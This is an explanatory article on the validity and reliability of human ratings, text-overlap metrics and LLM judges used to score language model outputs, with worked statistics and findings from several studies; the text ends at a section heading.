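# Human Ratings and Automatic Metrics: Validity and Reliability in Measuring the Quality of Language Model Outputs

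## What validity and reliability mean for a quality score

Language models write answers, summaries, translations and program code, most of which can't be checked against an answer key. Anyone who builds or buys a model therefore has to measure the quality of its output by asking people to judge it or by computing a score. Both methods produce errors, but the kinds of errors differ. Most of the terms for these errors come from educational and psychological testing, where researchers have studied exam scoring for more than a century.

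Suppose a shop runs an assistant that answers customers' questions about their orders. Version A is in service, and the engineers have built version B. They want to know whether B's answers are more helpful, so they have both versions answer 500 real customer questions.

There are several ways to measure the quality of a language model's answers. In human rating, people read the answers and grade each one, or pick the better of a pair. A text-overlap metric such as BLEU or ROUGE counts the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference answer. A learned metric is a model trained, usually on past human ratings, to predict quality scores. An executable test runs the output and checks the result. For example, if an assistant issues refunds, a script can confirm that the right sum went to the right account. An LLM judge is a second language model that grades the answer according to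 instructions. All of these except human rating are automatic metrics, which means that no person is needed to compute the score.

### Construct, validity, reliability

Helpfulness is the engineers' construct, the property they want to measure. They can't observe it directly, so they have to choose something observable to stand for it, and there are many options. *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 122 studies of assistants much like this one and found a large variety of constructs and measurement methods, often with no clear explanation of how the method followed from the construct. "Helpful" could mean that the customer's problem was solved, that the answer was easy to read, or that the customer left with a better opinion of the shop. Version B could be better by one of these definitions and worse by another.

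Validity is the degree to which a score supports the interpretation someone gives it. The American Educational Research Association (AERA) and two other bodies publish the testing field's reference work, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. Its chapter *Validity* applies the term only to an interpretation for a given use, not to a test itself. An average grade of 4.2 out of 5 from crowd workers may be good evidence that people find B's answers clear, but it is much weaker evidence that B settles more complaints, because the crowd workers were not customers with missing parcels.

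According to the same chapter, a measure can miss its construct by leaving part of it out or by responding to something outside it. Text overlap does both. In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) collected 1,455 distinct answers from question-answering systems. They had crowd workers mark the answers right or wrong and compared the marks with ROUGE-L, which scores overlap from 0 to 1. Of the 1,100 answers marked correct, 815 scored below 0.5. One system defined onomatopoeia correctly but scored 0.23 because the reference answer used different words.

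Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, stress that the investigator has to decide what counts as a repetition, and that no choice is right for every purpose. The engineers could bring in new raters, run the LLM judge again on the same answers, or draw another 500 questions. A text-overlap metric is perfectly reliable when it scores the same answers again, but its average can still change when the questions change.

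In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) studied HELM, a benchmark that ranks language models on 16 groups of tasks. Cutting the number of test examples to a tenth left the ranks almost unchanged. But when they resampled the groups of tasks, they found that an equally defensible selection would quite likely have produced a different ranking and a different winner. Calling HELM "reliable" would therefore tell a reader very little without specifying that it was reliable over examples but not over tasks.

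### What a single score contains

A simple equation ties the two ideas together:

score = true value + systematic error + random error

The true value is how helpful the answer actually is. Random error changes from one repetition to the next and averages out to zero, as when one rater is tired or another misreads the question. Systematic error stays the same across repetitions, as when raters in general give long answers more credit than they deserve. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) brought this framework from testing to the scoring of generated text. It links random error to reliability and systematic error to validity.

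When the engineers average many scores, adding ratings or answers reduces variance, which is the spread of an estimate across repetitions. It does not reduce bias, which is systematic error. If B writes longer answers than A and raters overvalue length, B will have the same undeserved advantage with 50,000 ratings as with 500.

Bias that affects both versions equally cancels when the engineers subtract one average from the other, but bias often affects them unequally, sometimes in ways that are hard to foresee. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against checklists for which he knew the correct marks. The judge gave credit for 10.4% of the points that answers had missed and denied credit for only 0.1% of the points they had made. This leniency raises the weaker version's score more, because that version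 misses more points. At these rates, the measured gap between A and B would be about a tenth too small.

Bias is worse when it is correlated with what is being studied. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes an experiment on teams of AI agents in which an LLM judge counted false statements. The judge flagged anything incompatible with the facts, including an agent's report that a teammate had got something wrong. Such reports were correlated with the experimental treatment, so the miscount distorted the comparison. Labels from three capable judges reproduced the error when scored in the same way, so checking whether the judges agreed would not have revealed it.

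In testing theory, Lee and Harris define a "true score" as the average of the observed scores over all repetitions. It includes any bias that every repetition shares, so it can differ from the true value in the equation. The equivalent for the assistant is the true human score, which is the average rating a version would receive from unlimited ratings under a fixed protocol (the same instructions, scale and context for the raters). It equals the true value only if the protocol is free of bias.

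The random part is easier to measure. When each answer gets one rating, those ratings vary for two reasons: the answers differ in quality, and raters differ over the same answer. The two variances add up:

variance of one rating = variance between outputs + rater noise

Reliability is the first term's share of the total. Chaganty and colleagues estimated both terms for crowd workers who graded machine-written summaries from 1 to 3. For overall quality, the variance between summaries and the rater noise were both 0.28, so a single rating had a reliability of 0.5, meaning that half the variation in scores came from differences between raters. The reliability chapter of the AERA *Standards* treats all such differences between qualified raters as error (AERA's *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement* (2014)). This convention fits a question such as "is the refund amount correct?" better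 than "is the tone right?".

Because reliability is a share, it depends on the answers as well as on whoever scores them. Zhu simulated a judge with a constant error rate of 4.72% on checklist items and changed only how much the answers differed in quality. KR-20, a standard reliability coefficient for yes/no items, ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. On his real answers, it was 0.5223 for the judge's marks and 0.5231 for the correct marks, so a scorer that never errs would have looked almost no more reliable than the judge. If A and B both answer nearly every question well, the engineers will find low reliability even with careful raters, because the answers differ too little in quality.

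The standard error of measurement avoids some of this trouble because it is in the same units as the score. It equals the standard deviation of the scores times the square root of one minus the reliability. Xiao and colleagues calculated it for METEOR, another text-overlap metric, over 17 summarisation models. With a standard deviation of 0.38 and a reliability of 0.966, the standard error was about 0.07. They advise against reading much into a smaller difference than this between two models.

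Questions of validity and reliability apply to both single answers and whole systems. At the output level, the engineers score each answer separately, perhaps to find those that would annoy a customer. At the system level, they average the scores of many answers to rate a version. Averaging removes much of the random error, so a measure that is poor at the output level can look good at the system level. Chaganty and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.31 between ROUGE-L and human judgement across one question-answering system's answers, although the two correlated well across systems.

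### Agreement beyond chance

The quickest check on raters is to have two of them mark the same answers and count how often they agree. That count flatters them. Suppose two raters each mark 100 of B's answers as acceptable or not. They agree on 80, and each accepts 80. Two people who accepted 80% of answers at random, without reading any, would both accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of them and both reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would agree on 68% by luck. Cohen's kappa takes that luck out:

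kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here that is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so the raters are a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Given the totals, they must have both accepted 70 answers, both rejected 10 and disagreed on 20. Each rater rejected 20 answers, and the other accepted half of those. Kappa is low because the raters agree so little on the bad answers, which are the ones the engineers care about most.

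The same raw agreement can produce quite different kappas. Two people who screened the same 64 papers for the review by Braggaar and colleagues disagreed on 13, which is again about 80% agreement, but kappa was 0.491, which implies chance agreement of about 0.60. If the shop's raters had each accepted 50 answers instead of 80, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.60. Kappa depends on the mix of good and bad answers, much as reliability depends on their spread, so a fixed cut-off for "good" agreement doesn't transfer well from one set of answers to another.

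### More raters, and what noise does to a correlation

If one rater is unreliable, the engineers can average several. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the gain. Where r is the reliability of one rater and k the number of raters,

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.5 and four raters, this is 2 / 2.5 = 0.8. The formula holds because averaging k ratings divides the variance from rater noise by k and leaves the variance between outputs unchanged. In Chaganty's figures both variances are 0.28, so averaging four ratings reduces the noise to 0.07 and gives a reliability of 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.07) = 0.8. Each additional rater helps less, with eight raters giving 0.89 and sixteen giving 0.94.

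Reliability near 0.5 for a single rater is not unusual, even with training. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) trained four people to grade one-sentence interpretations of interview excerpts, and three of them graded each interpretation. Reliability was between 0.492 and 0.545 for one rater, depending on the criterion, and between 0.744 and 0.782 for the average of three, as the Spearman-Brown formula gives.

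Spearman-Brown assumes that raters' errors are independent, but averaging their scores does not remove a preference they all share. Individual habits matter too, since a harsh rater is harsh on every answer. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that when the statistical analysis tracked individual raters across items, the best number of raters per item on a set of toxicity ratings rose from 9 to 20.

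Rater noise also affects how good an automatic metric appears. The usual way to test one is meta-evaluation: compute its scores, collect human ratings of the same outputs, and report the correlation. Noise on either side pulls that correlation towards zero, by a known amount:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of metric × reliability of ratings)

The true correlation is the one the engineers would see if there were no random error. Suppose a learned metric has a reliability of 0.95 and a true correlation of 0.8 with human ratings. If they compare it with one rater per answer (reliability 0.5), they will see a correlation of 0.8 × √(0.95 × 0.5), or about 0.55. If they compare the same metric with the average of four raters (reliability 0.8), they will see about 0.70. Even a metric with a true correlation of 1 and no noise of its own could not be expected to exceed 0.71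 against a single rater.

Published correlations are therefore hard to interpret on their own. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) lists correlations of 0.40 to 0.54 between seven LLM judges and human ratings of how relevant a summary is. Such a correlation could come from a mediocre judge and precise ratings or from a good judge and noisy ratings, and readers can't tell which without knowing how reliable the ratings are.

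So low reliability can hide validity, but high reliability doesn't make a measure valid. A score that never varies is perfectly repeatable but can't distinguish one output from another. The LLM judge in Han's study came close to this, giving 59 of 60 outputs the same top mark for coherence. Other scores vary but measure the wrong quality. When Xiao and colleagues prompted G-Eval, an LLM judge, to rate the coherence of summaries, its scores correlated at 0.65 with experts' coherence ratings but at 0.75 with both their fluency ratings and their relevance ratings. The experts' ratings had a milder version of the same problem. They were very consistent across articles, with coefficients of 0.91 and above, but the same expert's marks for coherence and relevance correlated at 0.65 to 0.71, nearly as strongly as two different experts' marks for coherence. The experts may have been rating their general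 impression of a summary when asked for coherence and relevance.

### In what sense there is a trade-off

Improving validity doesn't have to reduce reliability, or the reverse, although people often speak of a trade-off between them. Systematic and random error are separate terms in the equations, and a clearer rating protocol can reduce both.

Chaganty and colleagues also asked workers to correct the summaries and measured how much the workers changed them. This cut the rater noise to 0.07, compared with a variance between summaries of 0.18, which gives a reliability of 0.72. The amount of correction arguably measures something a little different from overall quality, though. Correction also cost about $0.40 per summary, against $0.15 for grading. By the Spearman-Brown formula, spending $0.40 per summary on extra grades would have given a reliability of about 0.73, so correction was no more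 reliable for the same money.

A limited budget can also keep raters from covering the whole construct. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) describes a track at TREC, a long-running evaluation exercise for search systems, that tested whether the sources systems cite support their answers. Systems could cite up to 20 passages per sentence, and the organisers could not afford to check them all. They had human judges read only the first passage for each sentence, which let them cover more topics. This gave them a steadier average but a narrower measure of support.

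The shop's engineers face a similar choice. Suppose they can pay for 2,000 ratings per version, and that rater noise and quality differences are as large as in Chaganty's summary data. If four raters grade each of 500 answers, each answer gets a fairly reliable grade, and the version's average has a standard error of 0.026 on the three-point scale. If one rater grades each of 2,000 answers, the standard error falls to 0.017, but about half the variance in the grades is rater noise. The second plan is better for deciding between A and B, while the first is better for finding bad answers or checking an automatic metric on individual outputs.

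Either plan may fail to detect a small difference. In a paired comparison, raters pick the better of two answers. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for the number of comparisons needed, which is 2.63 divided by the square of the margin over 50%. If B wins 56% of comparisons in a pilot, the margin is 0.06 and the engineers need about 731 comparisons. With a budget of 500 they may well find no significant difference, and they should attribute that to the budget rather than conclude that A and B are equally good. An automatic metric could score a hundred thousand answers overnight and leave almost no random error in the averages, but any bias in the metric would remain, and the narrow error bars would not reflect it.

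## The case for human judgement as the standard

People who treat human judgement as the standard argue that an answer exists for somebody to read and use, so it is good to the extent that it serves that reader. On this view, a metric can be trusted only if it predicts readers' judgements, and only for the kinds of text on which someone has checked those predictions. The U in both BLEU and ROUGE stands for "understudy", because their inventors meant them to stand in for human evaluation.

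Ehud Reiter, who has worked on text generation since 1990, has long defended human evaluation. In *NLG Evaluation*, Reiter (2026) argues for it on the grounds that language models now sometimes write better than people, a reason that hardly applied when BLEU was new. A metric that compares an answer with a human-written reference can't register an improvement on the reference, since any departure from it lowers the score. Reiter also points out that nearly all model output is now fluent, which leaves accuracy, omissions and fit to the situation to be judged.

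### How a correct answer gets a low score

The definition of onomatopoeia that scored 0.23 shows the mechanism. ROUGE-L, as defined by Lin, in *ROUGE* (2004), depends on the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The reference answer was "It is defined as a word, which imitates the natural sounds of a thing", which has 14 words. The system's answer began "the naming of a thing or action by a vocal imitation" and went on "of the sound associated with it (as buzz, hiss)", which makes 20 words. The calculation has four steps:

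1. The longest common subsequence is "the … of a thing", which is 4 words long.
2. Recall, the share of the reference that the answer reproduces, is 4/14 = 0.286.
3. Precision, the share of the answer that comes from the reference, is 4/20 = 0.200.
4. ROUGE-L is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.286 × 0.200 / (0.286 + 0.200) = 0.235.

Three of the four matching words are "the", "of" and "a". The words that carry the definition, "imitates" and "imitation", don't match because their endings differ. Ignoring word endings wouldn't help here, because the longest common subsequence would still be four words.

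ROUGE-L can also score a wrong answer too highly. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". The sentence "police kill the gunman" scores 0.75, and "the gunman kill police", which swaps killer and victim, scores 0.5. The example shows, as Lin intended, that ROUGE-L scores the right sentence higher, but the wrong sentence still scores twice as high as the correct definition of onomatopoeia.

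### Ranking systems well and answers badly

The onomatopoeia question comes from MS MARCO, a dataset in which systems answer questions from paragraphs of text. The 1,455 answers that Chaganty and colleagues collected divide as follows:

| | ROUGE-L above 0.5 | ROUGE-L below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 285 (19.6%) | 815 (56.0%) |
| Incorrect | 19 (1.3%) | 336 (23.1%) |

Of the answers that scored above 0.5, 94% were correct. A low score was almost uninformative, because 71% of the answers below 0.5 were correct, compared with about 76% of all answers. Some of the scoring errors came from wrong reference answers. For a question about when a pregnant woman can first feel the fetus move, the reference answer was "37 to 41 weeks", which is wrong, and the systems that repeated it scored a perfect 1.0. Crowd workers judged only 73.5% of the reference answers correct, about two percentage points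 more than for the best system.

ROUGE-L still correlated well with human judgement across systems, even though the correlation was only 0.31 across one system's answers, because averaging reduced the noise in single scores. Suppose, for illustration, that correct answers score 0.40 on average and wrong ones 0.25, and that single scores have a standard deviation of 0.22. For a system that is right 70% of the time, the correlation between score and correctness is then about 0.31, as in the real data. That system averages 0.355, and one that is right 60% of the time averages 0.34. On any one question, this difference is small compared with the noise. Over 10,000 questions, each average has a standard error of about 0.002, so ROUGE-L will almost always put the two systems in the right order.

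This works only if the metric lowers the scores of both systems' correct answers equally. Suppose the better system uses more of its own words, so that its correct answers average 0.35 instead of 0.40. Its overall average falls to 0.32, below the worse system's 0.34, and a larger test would make the wrong result look more certain. The risk is real, because Chaganty and colleagues found that overlap metrics correlated better with human judgement for systems that copied phrases from the source paragraphs. Their study covered four systems, and a good correlation across four is weak evidence about a fifth that writes differently, as the shop's version B may well do.

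### An early test on weather forecasts

Reiter and Belz (2009), in *An Investigation into the Validity of Some Metrics*, had already found that metrics could track one aspect of quality but miss another. They studied short wind forecasts for offshore oil rigs, written by six computer systems and by professional forecasters. Fourteen experienced forecast readers saw the raw weather data and gave each text separate ratings from 1 to 7 for clarity and accuracy. Reiter and Belz then scored the same texts with five overlap metrics, including versions of BLEU and ROUGE, against references written by three meteorologists.

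Across the seven sources, the metrics' correlations with readers' ratings ranged from 0.40 to 0.70 for clarity and from −0.12 to −0.38 for accuracy. A simple template-filling system ranked second for accuracy in the readers' ratings but last on all five metrics. SumTime, which readers rated highest for both clarity and accuracy, ranked fifth or sixth on every metric. Readers also rated its forecasts as more accurate than the professionals' (5.07 against 4.11). Reiter and Belz's explanation is that overlap with a reference measures how closely a text matches what writers produce, which isn't always what readers need.

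Seven sources are very few for a correlation, and Reiter and Belz concede that none of their correlations would be significant under a strict test. The negative ones may be due to chance. The high rating for SumTime is more reliable because it rests on 28 ratings per source. There is also evidence that the metrics tracked readability, which mattered less to readers than accuracy. In an earlier study of SumTime, when readers found one forecast easier to read and another more accurate, they preferred the more accurate one overall in 55% of cases and the more readable one in 18%.

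### Validity depends on the task

Text overlap is still useful in some settings. Doostmohammadi, Holmström and Kuhlmann (2024), in *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?*, compared metrics with human ratings on 20 English tasks, some requiring only a word or a label and others free text. Three people rated each output's correctness from 1 to 3. Each metric's score was its pairwise accuracy, the share of output pairs for which the metric and the human majority agree on which output is better or that the two are tied.

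On short answers, ROUGE-L reached an accuracy of 0.90, nearly as good as GPT-4 acting as an LLM judge with the reference answer in its prompt (0.93). On long answers, ROUGE-L fell to 0.48 and GPT-4 to 0.58. Both long-answer scores are poor, because human ratings tied on about 56% of pairs on average across the English tasks, so a rule that called every pair a tie would have scored about 0.56. Removing the reference answer reduced GPT-4's accuracy by 0.25 on short answers and 0.09 on long ones, and made it too lenient. Free-form tasks, for which people most want an LLM judge, often have no reference answer.

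Even where ROUGE-L ranks outputs well, the scores themselves can be misleading. In one task, the model had to say whether sentence B "entails" or "contradicts" sentence A. A wrong label shares two of its three words with the right one, so it scores 0.66. The shop's engineers could reasonably use ROUGE-L to compare versions on questions whose answer is a delivery date, but they would need another measure for replies to complaints.

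Later judges are better than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, but their performance still seems to depend on the task. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) reviewed metrics from word overlap to LLM judges and found that none correlated consistently with human judgement. A published correlation from one task therefore doesn't justify using the metric on another. Reiter similarly argues that LLM judges work well in some cases, but that many researchers use them without checking that theirs is one of those cases.

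### Experts and an LLM judge on executive decisions

More recent evidence comes from *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), a Sovrano AI study of business advice. Forty-seven experts wrote 413 problems based on cases they had worked on, and six language models answered them. Two experts graded each answer without knowing which model had produced it. They scored five qualities from 1 to 5, completed a checklist written for that problem, and ranked the six answers. Grading one problem took about five hours, and the whole exercise took more than 4,000 hours.

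Arnal and colleagues then used another model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, as an LLM judge to do the same grading. They also computed a version of ROUGE-L on 32 problems for which an expert had written a reference answer.

| Model | Experts' mean mark (1–5) | LLM judge's mean mark (1–5) | ROUGE-L (32 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 | 0.41 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 | 0.43 |
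| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 | 0.41 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 | 0.41 |
| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 | 0.36 |

ROUGE-L separates the weakest model from the rest but barely distinguishes the other five. The LLM judge ranks all six in the same order as the experts but exaggerates the gaps, with 1.82 points between best and worst compared with the experts' 1.10. It also scores Mistral Large below 3, the pass mark Arnal and colleagues set, while the experts score it just above.

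Arnal and colleagues conclude that human evaluation is unmatched for work of this kind, but their data support this better for the level of the marks than for the ranking. The judge's rankings agreed with those of a single expert more closely (Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, of 0.47 to 0.51) than two experts' rankings agreed with each other (0.34 to 0.43). They call this an artefact of the judge's wide spread of marks, but τ depends only on order, so stretching the scale can't raise it by itself. More likely, the judge makes less random error than a single expert, which raises the observed correlation. The judge and the experts also picked the same best model, though Arnal and colleagues tried only one judge.

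Part of the gap between the models and the experts comes from how the test was built. The best model passed 56.9% of the problems, while answers written by experts passed 92.4% of a subset of 33. But the experts had rewritten each problem until a smaller model failed at least 40% of the problem's checklist, and the people who wrote the human answers had also written the checklists. The blind rankings are less affected by this, and in them the graders preferred the human answer to all six models' answers 74% of the time.

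### A rater's opinion and a user's outcome

All the judgements so far are opinions about a text. If quality is what users experience, a more direct measure is what happens when people use the text. Reiter and Belz describe a trial of computer-written letters meant to help people stop smoking. The researchers sent 2,000 smokers either these letters or control letters and counted how many in each group quit. The trial cost £75,000 and took 20 months. In the earlier SumTime study, asking readers which forecasts they preferred took two months and needed no outside grant.

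Because opinions are much cheaper to collect than outcomes, researchers mostly collect opinions, and little is known about how well they predict outcomes. The few results that Reiter and Belz cite are mixed. In a study of data from neonatal intensive care, participants preferred graphs but were more likely to make correct decisions from written summaries. In tests where people had to pick out an object from a description, raters' marks for content correlated with how often people picked the right one.

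Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured outcomes in a randomised study of 1,298 people in the UK. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, each describing someone at home with symptoms. Participants had to choose a course of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they thought relevant. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned them to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, whatever they normally would, which was mostly internet search. They collected 600 responses in each of the four groups.

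When given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. The models alone identified the right course of action in 56.3% of cases. Their users did so in fewer than 44.2%, which was not significantly different from the control group.

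In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users left out information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of what the model needed. Users also often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and users' final lists were only slightly better at 39%. Those lists averaged just 1.33 conditions. Because one match was enough to count as correct, list length may explain some of the gap between the models and the users.

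Tests without human participants would have missed the problem. Models sometimes scored above 80% on medical exam questions about the same conditions, even where their users scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their results in each scenario were unrelated to those of real people. Expert raters might well have missed the problem too, because a doctor grading the models' direct answers would have seen a relevant condition named more than 90% of the time. The study counts against relying on ratings as well as metrics.

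Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, from participants who were imagining their symptoms. A newer model that asks better questions might close much of the gap, but no one could tell that from its exam scores. The shop's equivalent test is to give some customers version A and others version B, and count how many in each group have to contact the shop again.

### Errors that raters share

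The weakness of this view is that raters can make the same mistake, and adding more raters doesn't remove it. Chaganty and colleagues saw this in their pilots. They showed raters a question, a system's response and a source paragraph, and asked whether the response was correct according to the paragraph. Raters often said yes when the paragraph answered the question but had nothing to do with the response. Reiter mentions a newer danger that crowd workers may have a language model do the rating for them. Their ratings would then share that model's errors but look like independent human opinions.

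Defenders of human judgement reply that this is a reason to improve the rating protocol and choose better raters. There is some evidence for that. Chaganty and colleagues fixed their problem by adding a final question that asked raters to double-check the response against the paragraph. Making raters highlight the text that supported their verdict also improved quality, at no extra cost. Reiter reports a move away from rating scales towards having knowledgeable people mark specific problems in a text. In EuroExec, the two experts' overall marks correlated at only 0.29, and their checklist results at 0.52. (Why raters differ at all is a separate question, and not all of the difference need be error.)

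The reply has limits. Graders who agree more closely on a checklist can still share a mistake, since one expert wrote each checklist and both graders will overlook whatever that expert forgot. Some qualities also remain hard to rate even with better instructions. Chaganty and colleagues dropped their questions about focus and coherence because raters couldn't reliably find such faults in short summaries. They could recognise their raters' mistake only because they had the source paragraph to compare with. A business plan or a reply to an angry customer has no such paragraph, and a mistake that all the experts share may be discovered only when someone acts on the advice.

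Better protocols and better raters also cost more, and a team that changes its assistant every week can't spend five hours of expert time on each question. Arnal and colleagues acknowledge that a second panel of experts would produce different numbers, and that adding newer models becomes harder as the original experts move on.

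## The case for automatic metrics: a small bias can cost less than a large variance

A second panel of raters will always give somewhat different scores from the first, and the difference tends to be larger when the panels are small. Because of this variation, people who prefer automatic metrics for comparing systems argue that a metric, though biased, can pick the better system more often than a small human study can if its bias is slight and its scores hardly vary.

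Most of the evidence comes from machine translation. Each year, people rate the output of competing translation systems for the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), and researchers test how well metrics reproduce the ratings. In 2020, the human raters disagreed with most metrics about which of two systems was better, and a second human evaluation of the pair agreed with the metrics. Wei and Jia (2021) recount this case and offer a statistical explanation for it in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*.

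### The break-even number of ratings

Suppose raters score a system's outputs from 0 to 100, and the aim is to estimate its true human score, which is the average it would get from unlimited ratings. The average of n independent ratings has no bias relative to that target, so its expected squared error is simply its variance:

squared error of the human average = rating variance / n

Now suppose a metric uses the same scale and has scored so many outputs that its own variance is negligible. It misses the target by the same amount every time:

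squared error of the metric = bias²

The metric therefore has the lower squared error whenever

n < rating variance / bias²

If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 and the metric's bias is 2 points, the break-even number of ratings is 625 / 4, or about 156. The metric is more accurate than a study with 100 ratings and less accurate than one with 200. The break-even number is very sensitive to the bias, rising to 625 if the bias is 1 point and falling to 25 if it is 5 points.

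When a metric is used to choose between two systems, any bias they share cancels, so only the difference between their biases matters. Suppose the metric's bias varies independently and normally from system to system, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The break-even number is then 156 ratings per system, as before. With that many ratings, the human study and the metric would each pick the better of two systems 3 points apart about 86% of the time. If the two systems' biases have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the systems write in similar ways, more of the bias cancels and the break-even number doubles.

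Using the formula requires knowing the metric's bias. With 156 ratings, the standard error of the human average is 2 points, as large as the bias itself. When a team has too few ratings for the human average to be more accurate than the metric, it usually also has too few to estimate the metric's bias. This is less of a problem if the metric predicts individual ratings well, which is the idea behind correcting automatic scores with a few human ratings. In practice, the team has to estimate the bias from past evaluations of other systems and assume that its own system resembles them.

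### Separating bias from noise

Wei and Jia used WMT evaluation data from 2016 to 2019 on translation into English. They paired systems from the same year and source language, which gave them 1,324 pairs from 261 systems, with roughly 1,300 to 5,600 human ratings per system. For each pair, they checked whether a metric and the raters ranked the same system higher. The metric's observed error is the share of pairs on which the two rankings differ.

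Observed error mixes several things together. The raters' pick may be wrong because the number of ratings is finite, and the metric's pick might change with different test sentences. Wei and Jia therefore defined two ideal picks for each pair: the true pick, which unlimited ratings would give, and the metric's settled pick, which it would make with unlimited test sentences. The observed error then breaks down as

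observed error = c₀ × noise + bias + c₁ × variance

- Noise is the chance that a human study of the actual size misses the true pick.
- Bias is 1 if the metric's settled pick is wrong and 0 if it is right.
- Variance is the chance that the metric departs from its settled pick on a particular test set.
- c₁ is +1 if the settled pick is right and −1 if it is wrong, because departing from a wrong pick gives the right answer by luck.
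- c₀ is twice the metric's chance of making the true pick, minus 1. If the metric is no better than a coin toss on a pair, c₀ is zero and noise in the human pick makes no difference.

For a hypothetical pair, the human study is wrong 10% of the time. The metric's settled pick is right, but the metric departs from it on 20% of test sets. Then c₀ is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and the observed error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.26. A direct count also gives 0.26, because the human study and the metric disagree when only the study is wrong (0.8 × 0.1) or only the metric is (0.2 × 0.9).

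Nobody can collect unlimited ratings, so Wei and Jia used the bootstrap, treating their full data as the truth and resampling it 10,000 times with replacement. They did the same with SummEval, a dataset in which three experts rated 100 summaries from each of 17 systems, giving 136 pairs of systems. The table shows results for some of the measures. BERTScore compares words by their representations inside a language model, so synonyms can match, while chrF counts shared sequences of characters.

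| Measure | Observed error | From noise | From bias | From variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Translation (WMT)** | | | | |
| Second human study of the same size | 0.065 | 0.019 | 0 | 0.047 |
| BERTScore | 0.102 | 0.003 | 0.086 | 0.013 |
| chrF | 0.124 | 0.010 | 0.105 | 0.009 |
| BLEU | 0.141 | 0.008 | 0.127 | 0.007 |
| **Summaries (SummEval)** | | | | |
| Second human study of the same size | 0.067 | 0.022 | 0 | 0.046 |
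| ROUGE | 0.296 | −0.006 | 0.294 | 0.008 |
| BERTScore | 0.330 | −0.004 | 0.338 | −0.004 |

A metric's average bias is the share of pairs it would get wrong even with unlimited test sentences. For BERTScore on translation, this is 8.6%. A human study as large as WMT's gets about 4.7% wrong, so it is more accurate than BERTScore, which can outperform only smaller human studies.

On summaries, the metrics' bias is far too large for the argument to hold. ROUGE would put 29% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Wei and Jia found that no metric came close to the experts on this dataset, however few expert ratings they used.

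### What a metric is worth in ratings

Wei and Jia then found that a human study of translation makes as many mistakes as BERTScore when it has only about 600 ratings per system. WMT ratings have a standard deviation of about 29 points, so by the break-even formula, BERTScore performs as if its bias varied by about 1.2 points from system to system.

They also considered a "perfect annotator" who always gives a translation its average human score. About 300 judgements from this annotator are as good as BERTScore. That is about half the number needed from real annotators, because rater noise accounts for roughly half the variance in the ratings. In the 2019 data, the standard deviation was 28.81 points for single ratings and 19.27 for the translations' average scores, which gives variances of 830 and 371. Even a perfect annotator can misjudge a system, because a system translates some sentences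 better than others and the sample may contain too many of either kind.

Because of this remaining variance, detecting small differences takes a very large number of judgements. Wei and Jia calculated that finding a one-point difference with about 90% accuracy takes at least 10,000 perfect judgements. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so a three-point difference would take a ninth as many. That is a little over 1,100 perfect judgements, or about 2,500 ordinary ratings with the rater noise of 2019. The top five Chinese-to-English systems that year were within three points of each other.

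The figure of 10,000 is somewhat high because the calculation treats the two systems' scores as independent samples. If both systems translate the same sentences, some of the variation between easy and hard sentences cancels out, so fewer judgements are needed. But even 2,500 would exceed most budgets for testing one small change.

Metrics reach statistical significance more easily than human ratings do. The difference in BERTScore was significant for more than half of the pairs for which the difference in human ratings was not. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because significance here means only that the result would probably hold on other test sentences. With a bias of 1.2 points per system and the assumptions used above, BERTScore would correctly order two systems one point apart a little under three-quarters of the time, however significant the difference appeared. Those odds may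 be acceptable to a developer choosing between many small changes, but they are too poor to support a claim that one particular system is better.

### If the raters are biased too

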